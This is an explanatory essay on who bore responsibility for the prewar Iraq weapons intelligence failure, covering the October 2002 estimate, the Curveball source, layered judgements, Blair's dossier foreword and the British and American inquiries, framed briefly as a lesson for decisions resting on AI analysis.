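# Who answered for the Iraq weapons intelligence failure, and what it implies for decisions based on AI analysis

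## The Iraq weapons assessments and the inquiries into them

In March 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq. Their leaders had told the public, based on the work of their intelligence agencies, that Saddam Hussein's government possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. The claims were wrong. Between 2004 and 2016 official inquiries in the two countries produced five main reports on how this happened. The reports divide responsibility differently between the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons and the politicians who used their assessments.

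The dispute matters beyond Iraq because presidents and ministers routinely act on expert judgements they cannot check themselves. An official who relies on an AI system without being able to inspect its reasoning is in a similar position.

### How a secret report reaches a leader

An intelligence report is raw material, such as an agent's account of a conversation, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. An assessment is a written judgement that analysts draw from many such reports and other evidence, and leaders mostly read assessments. Validation, the step between the two, means checking whether a source had access to what he describes and is reliable. openDemocracy's *The Butler report*, a commentary on the 2004 British review, describes how uncertainty enters at every stage, from collection through validation to assessment.

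Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, better known as MI6) recruits agents abroad. According to the historian Richard Aldrich's *Whitehall and the Iraq War* (2005), SIS spent almost half a century keeping the officers who ran agents apart from its "requirements" sections, which checked the quality of the agents' reports before circulating them in Whitehall. In 1994, under pressure to save money after the Cold War, SIS merged the two, so the people producing the intelligence did more of their own quality control. SIS sent the reports to other parts of government, including the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Ministry of Defence's own analysts. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) sat at the top. Its members are senior officials, including the heads of the secret services, and it agrees assessments for ministers.

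The American system had more agencies, the most prominent being the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and relied less on a single channel. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how an analyst ordinarily works. Software searches the agencies' databases and builds a reading file, the analyst drafts a paper from it, and a manager, who often has not seen the raw intelligence, edits the paper and sends it up. Managers check a newcomer's paper closely but tend to edit only the prose of a senior analyst's paper. If no other agency is involved in the paper, one person's view can reach the president before any equally expert colleague has read it. The committee's staff found that this had happened a number of times.

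A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a subject. A senior officer manages the draft, specialists from each agency comment on it, and agency representatives then meet to debate the text. An agency that loses the argument can record its dissent in a footnote. Peers and outside experts review the result, and a board of agency heads approves it. The officers in charge told the committee that they would ideally have about three months for this process.

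The Iraq estimate of October 2002 took nineteen days. Four senators requested one between 9 and 17 September, before Congress voted on authorising war, and work had begun by the morning of the 12th. The drafters circulated a text on the 23rd and met the agencies' analysts for a single day on the 25th, and the board approved the estimate on 1 October. They skipped the peer review and the outside panel. A senior official later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have supplied "an amen chorus", since nobody held a different view. To save time, the drafters also started from the wording of existing papers, and the finished estimate built on twelve earlier products. This is normal practice, but it risks what intelligence professionals call layering, which means basing a new judgement on earlier ones without carrying their uncertainty forward.

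The leader at the end of this chain couldn't check the intelligence, partly because agencies guard the identity of their sources, even from most of their own analysts. The amount of work involved matters at least as much. To test the American assessments, the Senate committee's staff, which included many former analysts, worked for a year and interviewed more than 200 people. The agencies gave them about 15,000 pages at the outset and over 30,000 more on request. No president can do that before a decision, so the president receives an unverifiable assessment, one whose user cannot personally check its sources or reasoning before acting on it.

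The reader therefore depends on caveats, which state how far a judgement or its evidence can be relied on. Some formats have little room for them. The *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter in the report of the WMD Commission that President George W. Bush appointed, describes the short articles he received each morning in the President's Daily Brief. Their headlines conveyed no doubt, and when several articles in a row drew on one source, the repetition looked like confirmation.

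### From the estimate to the invasion and after

After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts in both countries discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than any agency had thought. Aldrich points out that the specialists who had underestimated Iraq were still in the field a decade later and were not keen to repeat the mistake. United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq refused to readmit them. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Bush settled on a policy of regime change at the end of 2001. The British government had been advised that it could not legally share that aim, and made disarming Iraq its objective instead.

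On 12 September 2002, the day work on the NIE got under way, Bush challenged the United Nations to deal with Iraq. The American public case had therefore started before the agencies' most authoritative paper on the subject existed. This is weaker evidence against the White House than it may seem, because the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) established that the agencies had made most of their basic errors, and passed them on to policymakers, well before October. On 24 September the British government published the September dossier, a document on Iraq's weapons with a foreword by the prime minister, Tony Blair. The dossier drew mainly on JIC assessments, as the Arms Control Association noted.

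The NIE followed a week later. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. According to the estimate, Iraq also had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, had resumed producing chemical agents, held a chemical stockpile of probably 100 to 500 metric tons, and had unmanned aircraft probably meant for spreading germs. Americans saw only an unclassified version that October. The White House released an extract from the secret text in July 2003, after the invasion, and the CIA released a further version in June 2004 (National Security Archive, 2004).

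Inspectors returned to Iraq after the Security Council passed resolution 1441 in November 2002, giving Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. By the end of February 2003 they had made more than 760 visits to about 500 sites. Peter Crail writes in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council in February that he had no evidence of stockpiles or of active chemical or biological programmes. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The NIE rested entirely on information from before the inspectors' return, and according to Crail's sources, neither the agencies nor the administration apparently acted to revisit it. The estimate seems never to have had a reassessment, meaning a formal review of a standing judgement when new evidence arrives.

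The British cabinet decided on 17 March to join the invasion, Parliament endorsed the decision the next day, and the war began the night after that.

The Iraq Survey Group, the team the CIA put in charge of the weapons search, reported on 6 October 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found*, the group concluded that Iraq had neither made nor held weapons of mass destruction for more than a decade before the invasion, though Saddam hoped to restart his programmes if sanctions eased. Of the NIE's main claims, only the one about missiles that exceeded the permitted range held up. In Britain, SIS had to withdraw some of its prewar reports after the war had started, and according to Aldrich it did not tell everyone who had received them.

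### Three questions about responsibility

People who disagree about blame for Iraq are often answering different questions. One is whether the assessment was sound, meaning that the evidence supported it and the analysts made clear how much they were guessing. This is separate from whether the assessment was right, because, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence remarks, an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. The WMD Commission thought that if the agencies had openly based their Iraq estimate on Saddam's past conduct, they would still have been wrong, but far more defensibly.

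Another question is whether leaders represented the assessment fairly in public. The analysts are at fault if a prime minister accurately reports a bad assessment, but he misleads the public if he drops the caveats from a cautious one, even if the weapons are later found.

Even a perfect assessment would not have settled whether the decision to go to war was justified. Germany's foreign intelligence service also believed that Iraq had such weapons, yet the German government opposed the war. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the war was not a last resort because diplomatic options were still open in March 2003, and that conclusion does not depend on the later failure to find weapons.

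The questions overlap if the assessments were politicised, meaning that analysts bent their judgements towards what policy required, either because someone pressured them or because they guessed what their readers wanted. Leaders would then share responsibility for an unsound assessment.

### What each inquiry could examine

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and attach consequences. To do so, that body must be given the right question. Britain held three inquiries before Lord Butler's. The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reported in July 2003, the Intelligence and Security Committee (a group of parliamentarians that reported to the prime minister) in September, and Lord Hutton, a judge who examined the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly, in January 2004. Aldrich considers the remits of all four inquiries too narrow. The Foreign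 Affairs Committee asked to question the intelligence chiefs and to read Joint Intelligence Committee papers. The government refused both requests, though the committee heard some extracts from the papers read aloud in private.

The five reports that matter most for the division of responsibility are these.

| Report | Members | Remit | Could it examine what politicians did with the assessments? |
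|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, first phase, July 2004 | Nine Republican and eight Democratic senators; Pat Roberts (Republican) chair, John D. Rockefeller IV (Democrat) vice chair | Quality of prewar intelligence on Iraq; whether the judgements were reasonable; whether anyone put pressure on analysts | Not their public statements, which the committee left to a second phase |
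| Butler Review, July 2004 | Lord Butler (chair), Sir John Chilcot, Lord Inge, Michael Mates MP, Ann Taylor MP | British intelligence on Iraq's weapons; how it differed from what searchers found after the war; coverage of the weapons trade elsewhere | In part: it covered the dossier but largely kept off high-level decisions |
| WMD Commission, March 2005 | Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (co-chairs), Richard Levin, John McCain, Henry Rowen, Walter Slocombe, William Studeman, Charles Vest, Patricia Wald | US assessments of weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan; current capabilities; reform of the agencies | No |
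| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, end of second phase, June 2008 | The same committee after changes of membership; Rockefeller chair, Christopher Bond (Republican) vice chair | Whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence; the work of two Pentagon offices | Yes for public statements, though not for the decision itself |
| Iraq Inquiry (Chilcot), July 2016 | Sir John Chilcot (chair), Sir Lawrence Freedman, Sir Martin Gilbert, Sir Roderic Lyne, Baroness Prashar | British decisions on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Yes, including the decision to go to war |

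The first three remits in the table were settled within ten days of one another. The National Archives' *Records of the Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* date the announcement of Butler's committee to 3 February 2004. Bush created the WMD Commission by executive order on 6 February, and the senators agreed to divide their work on 12 February. Whatever the motives, the reports available in 2005 contained much more about analysts than about leaders.

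The American commission read the articles on Iraq's weapons from the President's Daily Brief, which the White House had refused to show the Senate committee, but it had no authority to investigate what the president and his officials did with that intelligence. Silberman told reporters that the executive order had not directed the commission to look at policymakers' use of intelligence, and that its members all agreed the subject was outside their inquiry (Voice of America, 2005).

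The Senate committee had the authority to examine how the administration used the intelligence, but did not use it fully until 2008. Democrats wanted to compare the administration's prewar statements with the intelligence, while Republicans, who held the majority, wanted to examine only the quality of the intelligence. In February 2004 they agreed to do both, starting with the quality of the intelligence. The report on the agencies came out that July, so when President Bush ran for re-election in November, voters had the committee's findings on the analysts but not on his administration's statements. Roberts called the second phase one of his top priorities, but it stalled over its scope and over access to documents and officials. In November 2005 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, used a rarely invoked rule to force the Senate into closed session over the delay. Partial reports followed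 in 2006 and 2007. The committee, by then under a Democratic chairman, approved the report comparing speeches with intelligence by ten votes to five and released it on 5 June 2008.

The separation also limited what the second verdict could show. As Crail describes the method, the committee compared five major speeches and other statements with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before 19 March 2003 to see whether the documents supported the statements. It did not base its conclusions on what searchers found after the war or compare the statements with the inspectors' reports. An official's claim about Iraq's weapons could therefore count as substantiated if it matched the agencies' documents, even when it was false and even when inspectors in Iraq had already failed to find evidence for it.

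## The view that the analysts failed and leaders relied on them

The simplest explanation of the Iraq failure is that the intelligence agencies were at fault. On this view, analysts wrote confident assessments based on little evidence, officials who knew the weak points failed to communicate them, and presidents and prime ministers believed what they read. The evidence of the agencies' failings is very strong, at least in the American case, and comes mainly from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the WMD Commission, which both had access to the underlying intelligence. The evidence about what leaders believed, and why, is much weaker.

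### What the evidence supported

The Senate committee's staff compared each of the NIE's main claims with the intelligence behind it. The committee concluded that most of the key judgements, the summary at the front of the estimate, either overstated that intelligence or were unsupported by it. Members of both parties approved the report unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

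The committee found the nuclear claim poorly supported. Iraq was buying equipment that a nuclear programme could use, but all of it also had ordinary military or industrial uses, and nothing indicated that Iraq wanted it for a suspected nuclear site. Iraq's nuclear scientists did still work at their old institutions, but the committee found no evidence for the drafters' further claim that Iraq had recently regrouped and strengthened this staff. It also found no evidence that Iraq intended its small unmanned aircraft to deliver biological weapons. The US Air Force's analysts had written in a dissenting footnote that this was possible but that other missions were likelier, and the committee thought the footnote fit the evidence better than the main text did.

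The drafters wrote that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", which was more certain than the evidence justified. Analysts had good grounds for thinking that Iraq was technically able to make such weapons. They also knew that it was trying to buy dual-use materials, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and that it had never properly accounted for its old stocks. The committee thought an analyst could reasonably conclude from this that Iraq might have kept some weapons.

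The committee judged the analysts' work against a rule that intelligence officers commonly attribute to Colin Powell: analysts should tell readers what they know, what they don't know and what they think, and make clear which is which. Nearly everything the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 war. They presented the rest, which was what they thought, as knowledge. Some of their caveats made matters worse. The drafters warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons efforts, because Iraq was so good at hiding them. This would suggest to a reader that the programmes were larger than described, when the same gap in the evidence was compatible with there being no programmes.

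The WMD Commission reached much the same conclusion in 2005. It called the agencies' performance a "major intelligence failure" and said they should have been "less wrong" and, above all, more candid about what they did not know.

### Why the analysts did not doubt themselves

The analysts had decent reasons for suspecting Iraq, which had lied about its weapons before and had fooled them once. Their mistake was to stop letting evidence change that suspicion. Nuclear analysts at the CIA told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had no such source, and after 1998 the United States had no agents inside Iraq reporting on its weapons.

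Some sources outside the inner circle denied that Iraq had weapons. The Senate committee found that analysts and collectors (the officers who gather intelligence) assumed these sources were lying or ignorant, but valued sources who reported weapons. One source told the Americans that Iraq would never admit it had no such weapons, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. The commission thought he may have come closer to the truth than anyone else.

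After inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they visited a vaccine institute that the NIE's drafters had named as a germ-weapons site, and found no sign of weapons work. Analysts thought the inspectors were too inexperienced to see through Iraqi deception.

The same habit affected how analysts interpreted Iraq's trade. They reasoned that Iraq must want dual-use goods for weapons if it bought them through front companies, since an honest buyer has no reason to hide. But Iraq routinely bought harmless goods this way too, because the United Nations often refused materials with a possible weapons use, its procedures were slow, and front companies made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut. American analysts who monitored Iraq's compliance with the UN's Oil for Food Programme knew all this.

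The committee called the result "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a group fitting their opinions to what they believe is the consensus. The agencies had methods for challenging a consensus, such as assigning a "red team" to argue the other side, but didn't use them on the question of whether Iraq had weapons at all. The committee also blamed the analysts' managers. Managers up to the Director of Central Intelligence shared the presumption that Iraq had weapons and never made the analysts defend it, so the failure was one of whole agencies.

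Most foreign intelligence services thought the same, as defenders of the agencies point out, and this counts for something. But the commission noted that the services had been exchanging intelligence, and even analysis, without telling each other who their sources were. If five services receive the same man's story by different routes, their agreement adds little to his word. Neither the committee nor the commission found evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treats their sudden hardening in 2002 as a sign, but not proof, of undue influence.

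### Curveball

Lord Butler's committee found a similar weakness in Britain. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the committee criticised over-reliance on doubtful human sources and concluded that SIS had not properly scrutinised and validated their reports. This fits Aldrich's account of the 1994 merger inside SIS. The American record is far more detailed because the WMD Commission reconstructed one bad source's history almost week by week.

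"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad. In early 2000 he began telling a foreign intelligence service, which the commission does not name, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. The service passed the results of its interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence branch, which circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. The foreign service would not let American intelligence officers question him. It said that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English.

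Nobody on the American side took responsibility for validating the source. Defense HUMINT officials told the commission that they were only a "conduit", and that a source was validated if the analysts believed him. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent, technically feasible and compatible with other intelligence, and it was, but an engineer with some inside knowledge can invent a story that passes those tests. Someone also had to investigate whether he had held the job he described and why he was talking, and the commission regarded this as the collectors' work.

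Meanwhile the wording became more certain. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested that Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In late September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.

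The NIE's drafters then attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. The other sources had supplied one report each. One of them had come to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the Defense HUMINT Service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the service did not recall his report, and within two months analysts were using it again.

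Warnings about Curveball had begun in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him for medical tests. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident with germ weapons, and the Americans wanted to see whether he had been exposed or vaccinated. The tests were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. The officer mentioned these worries informally at the CIA, and the weapons analysts heard about them. CIA supervisors received the same worries by email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell used Curveball's information at the United Nations.

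In early 2001 the foreign service reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA's operations officers, who handle human sources, passed this on to the agency's weapons analysts but to nobody outside the CIA. That year two foreign services also pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the path Curveball said the mobile plants used. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

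The bluntest warning came at a lunch in late September or early October 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service asked its representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative answered that Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown and might be making it all up, and that the service would deny saying so if anyone asked. The division chief says he passed this to his superiors, his staff and the weapons analysts. He didn't think the warning was very important because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on the mobile plants and could not imagine, as he later put it, that Curveball was "it".

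On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, brought the two sides together. In a heated exchange, a manager from the division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had stopped providing it once he was allowed to stay in his new country. Satellite pictures confirmed only that he had been to some of the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate and that another source supported them. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary that played down the doubts.

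Memories of the next few weeks conflict. The manager says that she and her chief took their concerns to James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, and that Pavitt told her to leave the judgement to the analysts. Pavitt does not recall the meeting. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in the foreign service's country warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reporting. The division chief says he then told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and remembers him answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such conversation, but does remember asking the weapons analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances. The division chief also says he mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, which Tenet denies.

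The commission did not settle whose account of each conversation was right. It was confident that McLaughlin heard of the doubts in some form. It also observed that the doubts became milder as people wrote them down and passed them up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone in the CIA's leadership passed them to Powell or any other policymaker.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that the agencies let down leaders who relied on them. Powell and his staff spent days trying to remove every doubtful claim from the speech, with CIA officials there to help. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice on the other fabricator attended two of the preparatory meetings. He did not object, because he did not realise that the claims under discussion came from that man.

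After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer in Iraq had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme started there. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the fatal accident he claimed to have seen in 1998. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency recalled his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. Its investigators suspected that he had lied to get asylum.

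The agencies had stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active germ-weapons programme, relying almost entirely on Curveball, a man to whom they had no access. The commission thought this would have been questionable even if nobody had raised a doubt about him. The agencies accepted his story because it was what they already expected to hear. Since human sources sometimes lie, the commission did not treat his lies as the root of the error, nor did it treat the managers' failure to act on the warnings that way.

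### Layering

Lies played little part in the mistaken assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. It began with satellite photographs of a distinctive kind of tanker truck at Iraqi munitions depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts took their presence as a sign of chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of trucks that Iraq had already distributed these weapons to its forces, and concluded from this that Iraq must have started making them again within the past year. The NIE therefore said that much of Iraq's chemical stockpile had been "added in the last year".

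The judgment about recent production depended entirely on the trucks. After the war, imagery specialists re-examined one of the depots that had seemed most suspicious and saw routine maintenance and supply work. The trucks may have been there to carry water or put out fires. Even the apparent increase in activity was doubtful, because extra photographs may partly explain it. The United States had greatly expanded its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the month in which analysts began to notice more trucks, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed.

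Confidence in a conclusion should fall with each uncertain judgement in a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that a conclusion depends on three independent judgements, each 80% likely to be true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. With five such judgements, the chance is about 33%. A reader who sees only the last judgement, with its 80%, will be much more confident than the evidence allows.

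In the truck case each step took the previous one for granted, so the steps were not independent. The arithmetic is the same if 80% is the chance that each step holds given that the earlier ones do. The result measures only the support from this chain of reasoning, since Iraq could have been making nerve gas even if the trucks were full of water.

The multiplication also doesn't account for judgements that depend on the same assumption. Suppose an agency makes separate judgements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, again each 80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If all three depend on a single belief, for instance that Saddam would rearm as soon as the inspectors left, they can all be wrong together 20% of the time. The agencies were much closer to the second case. They thought they had several findings that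 supported one another, but to a large extent they had applied one assumption several times.

Analysts also let findings about one kind of weapon support judgements about another. A senior chemical-weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then Curveball's reports on germ weapons arrived, and the analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding those, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

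The Senate committee objected that the drafters did not tell readers how many uncertain steps their conclusions rested on. Neither inquiry objected to building on earlier work, which the committee called legitimate and often useful.

McLaughlin partly conceded this. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that he admitted in July 2004 that the key judgements lacked proper qualification, but argued that anyone who read the estimate from cover to cover would find "ample material for serious debate". He had a point, because the drafters acknowledged that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile and knew even less about the nuclear programme than before the 1991 war. But the admission about the nuclear programme appeared on page 13, after they had twice asserted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, so it did more to protect the drafters than to inform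 readers.

### The defence of good faith

Tony Blair made the leaders' case in the House of Commons on 14 July 2004, the day Butler reported. The Iraq Inquiry reproduces his statement in *The search for WMD*. He argued that several inquiries had examined his government's conduct and all had found the same thing: "No one lied. No one made up the intelligence." He said that nobody had put anything into the September dossier against the advice of the intelligence services, and that everyone had tried to do their best for the country in very difficult circumstances. He also said he had expected troops to find usable chemical or biological weapons soon after they entered Iraq.

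Butler's findings gave Blair some support. According to the Arms Control Association, the Butler committee found no evidence that the government had deliberately distorted the JIC's assessments. Blair's sincerity is also more plausible because a prime minister who knew that the weapons did not exist would have known that the invasion would expose him within months.

The corresponding argument for President Bush is that the agencies cleared what he said. In his State of the Union address of January 2003, he cited a British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The CIA reviewed the speech beforehand, and according to the WMD Commission, nobody in the intelligence agencies asked him to remove the line. American officials had held documents about a supposed uranium deal with Niger since October, but the CIA had still not checked whether they were genuine. They were crude forgeries, and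 one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. Bush's case is weaker than Powell's on Curveball because Tenet had previously told Congress and the White House that the CIA doubted the uranium reports, according to Kerr.

A leader who acted in good faith did not lie, but he may still have asked too few questions or failed to pass on doubts he had received. Blair came close to admitting this. In the same statement he accepted that the evidence had been "less certain and less well founded than was stated at the time", and he fully accepted the criticism that the dossier and his own foreword should have contained more caveats. Because the foreword was his, the analysts cannot be solely to blame for the caveats it lacked.

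Blair also argued that the war was justified even without the stockpiles. He said Saddam still intended to acquire such weapons and had kept a significant capability to make them, would never have co-operated fully with the inspectors, and would have started again once they left or sanctions eroded. Had Britain and America backed down, he said, they would not have made their later progress with Libya, and other dictators would have been emboldened. Whether or not this is a good case for the war, it fits awkwardly with the claim that the analysts misled him into it, because the more the decision rested on Saddam's intentions, the less it depended on the analysts' mistake about his stocks.

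### What better analysis would have changed

Even if the analysts had done everything the inquiries wanted, they would probably still have told their leaders that Iraq had some forbidden weapons. The commission did not fault them for starting from that hypothesis. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy his stocks and halt nuclear work, and even his senior military commanders apparently thought he had kept his weapons programmes. According to the postwar investigators, Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad, so he got rid of the weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors. The commission criticised the analysts for never considering that he might have done something like this, but conceded that considering it would probably not have changed their judgement.

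Better analysis could have made the October 2002 estimate less confident. Careful analysts would have written that Iraq had probably kept some chemical and biological weapons, but that they were mostly inferring this from its past behaviour and that the recent evidence was poor. The analysts can fairly be accused of hiding how much they were guessing. That is a serious charge, but a lesser one than giving the wrong answer, which almost any honest analyst would have given too.

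The thin evidence also makes it harder to hold the analysts responsible for the war. After the Senate report came out, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had had correct information. He thought that any war would have been more like the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo. His Democratic vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, told reporters that with accurate intelligence, "we in Congress would not have authorized that war" (Los Angeles Times). But nobody was in a position to write an estimate that got the answer right. Analysts could realistically have written only that Iraq probably had the weapons and that the evidence was thin. A year after the September 11 attacks, some senators would surely have voted for war on that basis.

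The senators were not neutral judges either, because members of Congress had also read the estimate, and blaming only the analysts was convenient for all its readers. Carafano (2004), in *The Senate Intelligence Report*, complained that the committee had not considered how well it had carried out its own oversight in the months before the war.

This view has the least direct evidence for its claim that leaders relied on the assessments. Kerr considers it unclear how much, if at all, the NIE influenced the administration. Vice President Dick Cheney had declared that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons before the estimate existed, and Congress, not the White House, had asked for it. Cheney may have been relying on similar claims that the agencies had been sending the White House for some time, or he and others might have believed in the weapons whatever the analysts wrote. The inquiries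 of 2004 and 2005 had remits too narrow to settle this for the Americans. For Britain, there is Blair's statement that the war was right even without the stockpiles. If he meant it, a more cautious assessment might not have stopped him.

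## The view that leaders claimed more than the assessments said

The analysts wrote with too much confidence, but they did record some doubts. People who blame leaders argue that they left out many of those doubts when they made the case for war to the public. This charge is easier to test than most arguments about Iraq, because it requires only comparing the assessment with the speech, not knowing what the speaker privately believed.

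The best-known British example is Blair's description of the intelligence as a whole. In March 2002 the JIC called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes "sporadic and patchy". SIS supplied some new reports in late summer, but in its assessment of 9 September the JIC still warned that "intelligence remains limited". On 24 September Blair told the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

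### One claim in five versions

The September dossier opened with Blair's foreword, followed by an executive summary and the main text. The table follows one claim, that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons, from the JIC's earlier assessments to the House of Commons. The first four rows rely on the Iraq Inquiry's executive summary.

| Where the claim appeared | What it amounted to |
|---|---|
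| JIC assessments, December 2000 to March 2002 | Iraq could resume making "significant quantities" of chemical and biological agents without detection, and might already have done so with VX, a nerve agent |
| Executive summary of the dossier | The JIC judged that Iraq had "continued to produce chemical and biological agents" |
| Main text of the dossier | There had been "recent" production, and Iraq had the means to deliver chemical and biological weapons; nothing about continued production of weapons |
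| Blair's foreword | Blair believed the assessed intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had "continued to produce chemical and biological weapons" |
| Blair in the Commons, 24 September | The intelligence concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that Saddam had continued to produce them |

The word "agents" in the summary became "weapons" in the foreword. An agent is the poison or germ itself, and it becomes a weapon when someone loads it into a shell, bomb or sprayer. The change matters less than it might seem, because a reader of the main text could reach much the same conclusion from the material on recent production and the means of delivery.

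The change from "judged" to "established beyond doubt" is more serious because it presents the analysts' inference, which might be mistaken, as a certainty. In the Commons, Blair also dropped "I believe" and attributed the conclusion to the intelligence.

Some of the hardening came from the JIC itself, which had moved from thinking that Iraq might have resumed making one nerve agent to judging that it had continued to produce chemical and biological agents in general. Lord Butler's committee thought the judgements in the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. The last two rows show Blair's own contribution.

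He also applied the foreword's "beyond doubt" to Saddam's continuing efforts to develop nuclear weapons. In the summary, the JIC had listed covert attempts to buy technology and materials that could be used for a bomb, a search for uranium in Africa, and the recall of specialists to the nuclear programme. These activities may be good reasons to suspect a weapons effort, but they don't establish one beyond doubt. Anyone who read on would also have learned that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

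### Chilcot's case against the foreword

Sir John Chilcot's inquiry asked whether Blair's statements went further than the assessed intelligence and, if so, whether that mattered. It compared the texts and found that the statements did go further, and it stressed that it was not relying on hindsight.

The Iraq Inquiry objected that Blair had deliberately based the sentence on what he believed the intelligence had established, rather than on what the JIC had judged. To the inquiry, this choice indicated a distinction between his beliefs and the JIC's judgements. It found support for this in the position that the JIC and Blair's officials took at the time, and in later evidence from some of them. The inquiry did not question that Blair believed what he wrote, and it accepted that a prime minister may argue for his government's policy.

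Politicians say "I believe" out of habit, so the inference from Blair's use of the phrase could be wrong. The finding holds either way, because the JIC had not told him that the matter was beyond doubt.

The inquiry thought Parliament and the public were unlikely to have distinguished between the authority of the foreword and that of the rest of the dossier. The government had wanted people to see the dossier as the JIC's product because this would give it authority. Both points count against a possible defence, that a foreword is obviously a politician's text and readers discount it.

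The extra certainty also affected how ministers treated Iraq's denials and the inspections. Iraq had agreed to let inspectors return by the time the dossier came out, and ministers judged Iraq's statements and the inspectors' success partly against the dossier's description of Iraq's capabilities. If it is beyond doubt that a country is making weapons, then its denial must be a lie and an inspection that finds nothing must have failed. Ministers did not take Iraq's denials seriously, and nobody challenged the judgements before the invasion. The government could instead have framed the debate around the questions that earlier inspectors had left open, such as what had become of material they could not account for.

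Something similar had already happened with estimates of Iraq's missing chemical and biological material. The British figures were extrapolations from the records of UNSCOM, the United Nations inspectorate of the 1990s. Officials warned that it was "inherently difficult to arrive at precise figures", and neither UNSCOM nor the British knew exactly what had existed or what Iraq had already destroyed. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, announced revised estimates on 2 May 2002, and government statements increasingly presented them as the benchmark for judging Iraq. Iraq was now supposed to produce the amounts missing from the records, and if some of that material had never existed, no honest answer could have closed the gap.

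The inquiry thought it understandable that ministers used more direct and less nuanced language than the JIC. But a minister can speak directly without leaving out the doubt, for example by saying "we think Iraq is making nerve gas, though the evidence is limited."

### The analysts' duty to correct

Chilcot put part of the blame for the foreword on the JIC, which he thought should have made clear that the assessed intelligence did not go as far as Blair had. The JIC had agreed the content of the dossier and accepted ownership of it, knowing that it was meant to inform a very controversial debate. In the inquiry's view, that ownership made the JIC responsible for protecting its own integrity. Blair's office had also sought the JIC's views on the foreword through its chairman, John Scarlett, which showed that the office expected the committee to raise any concerns.

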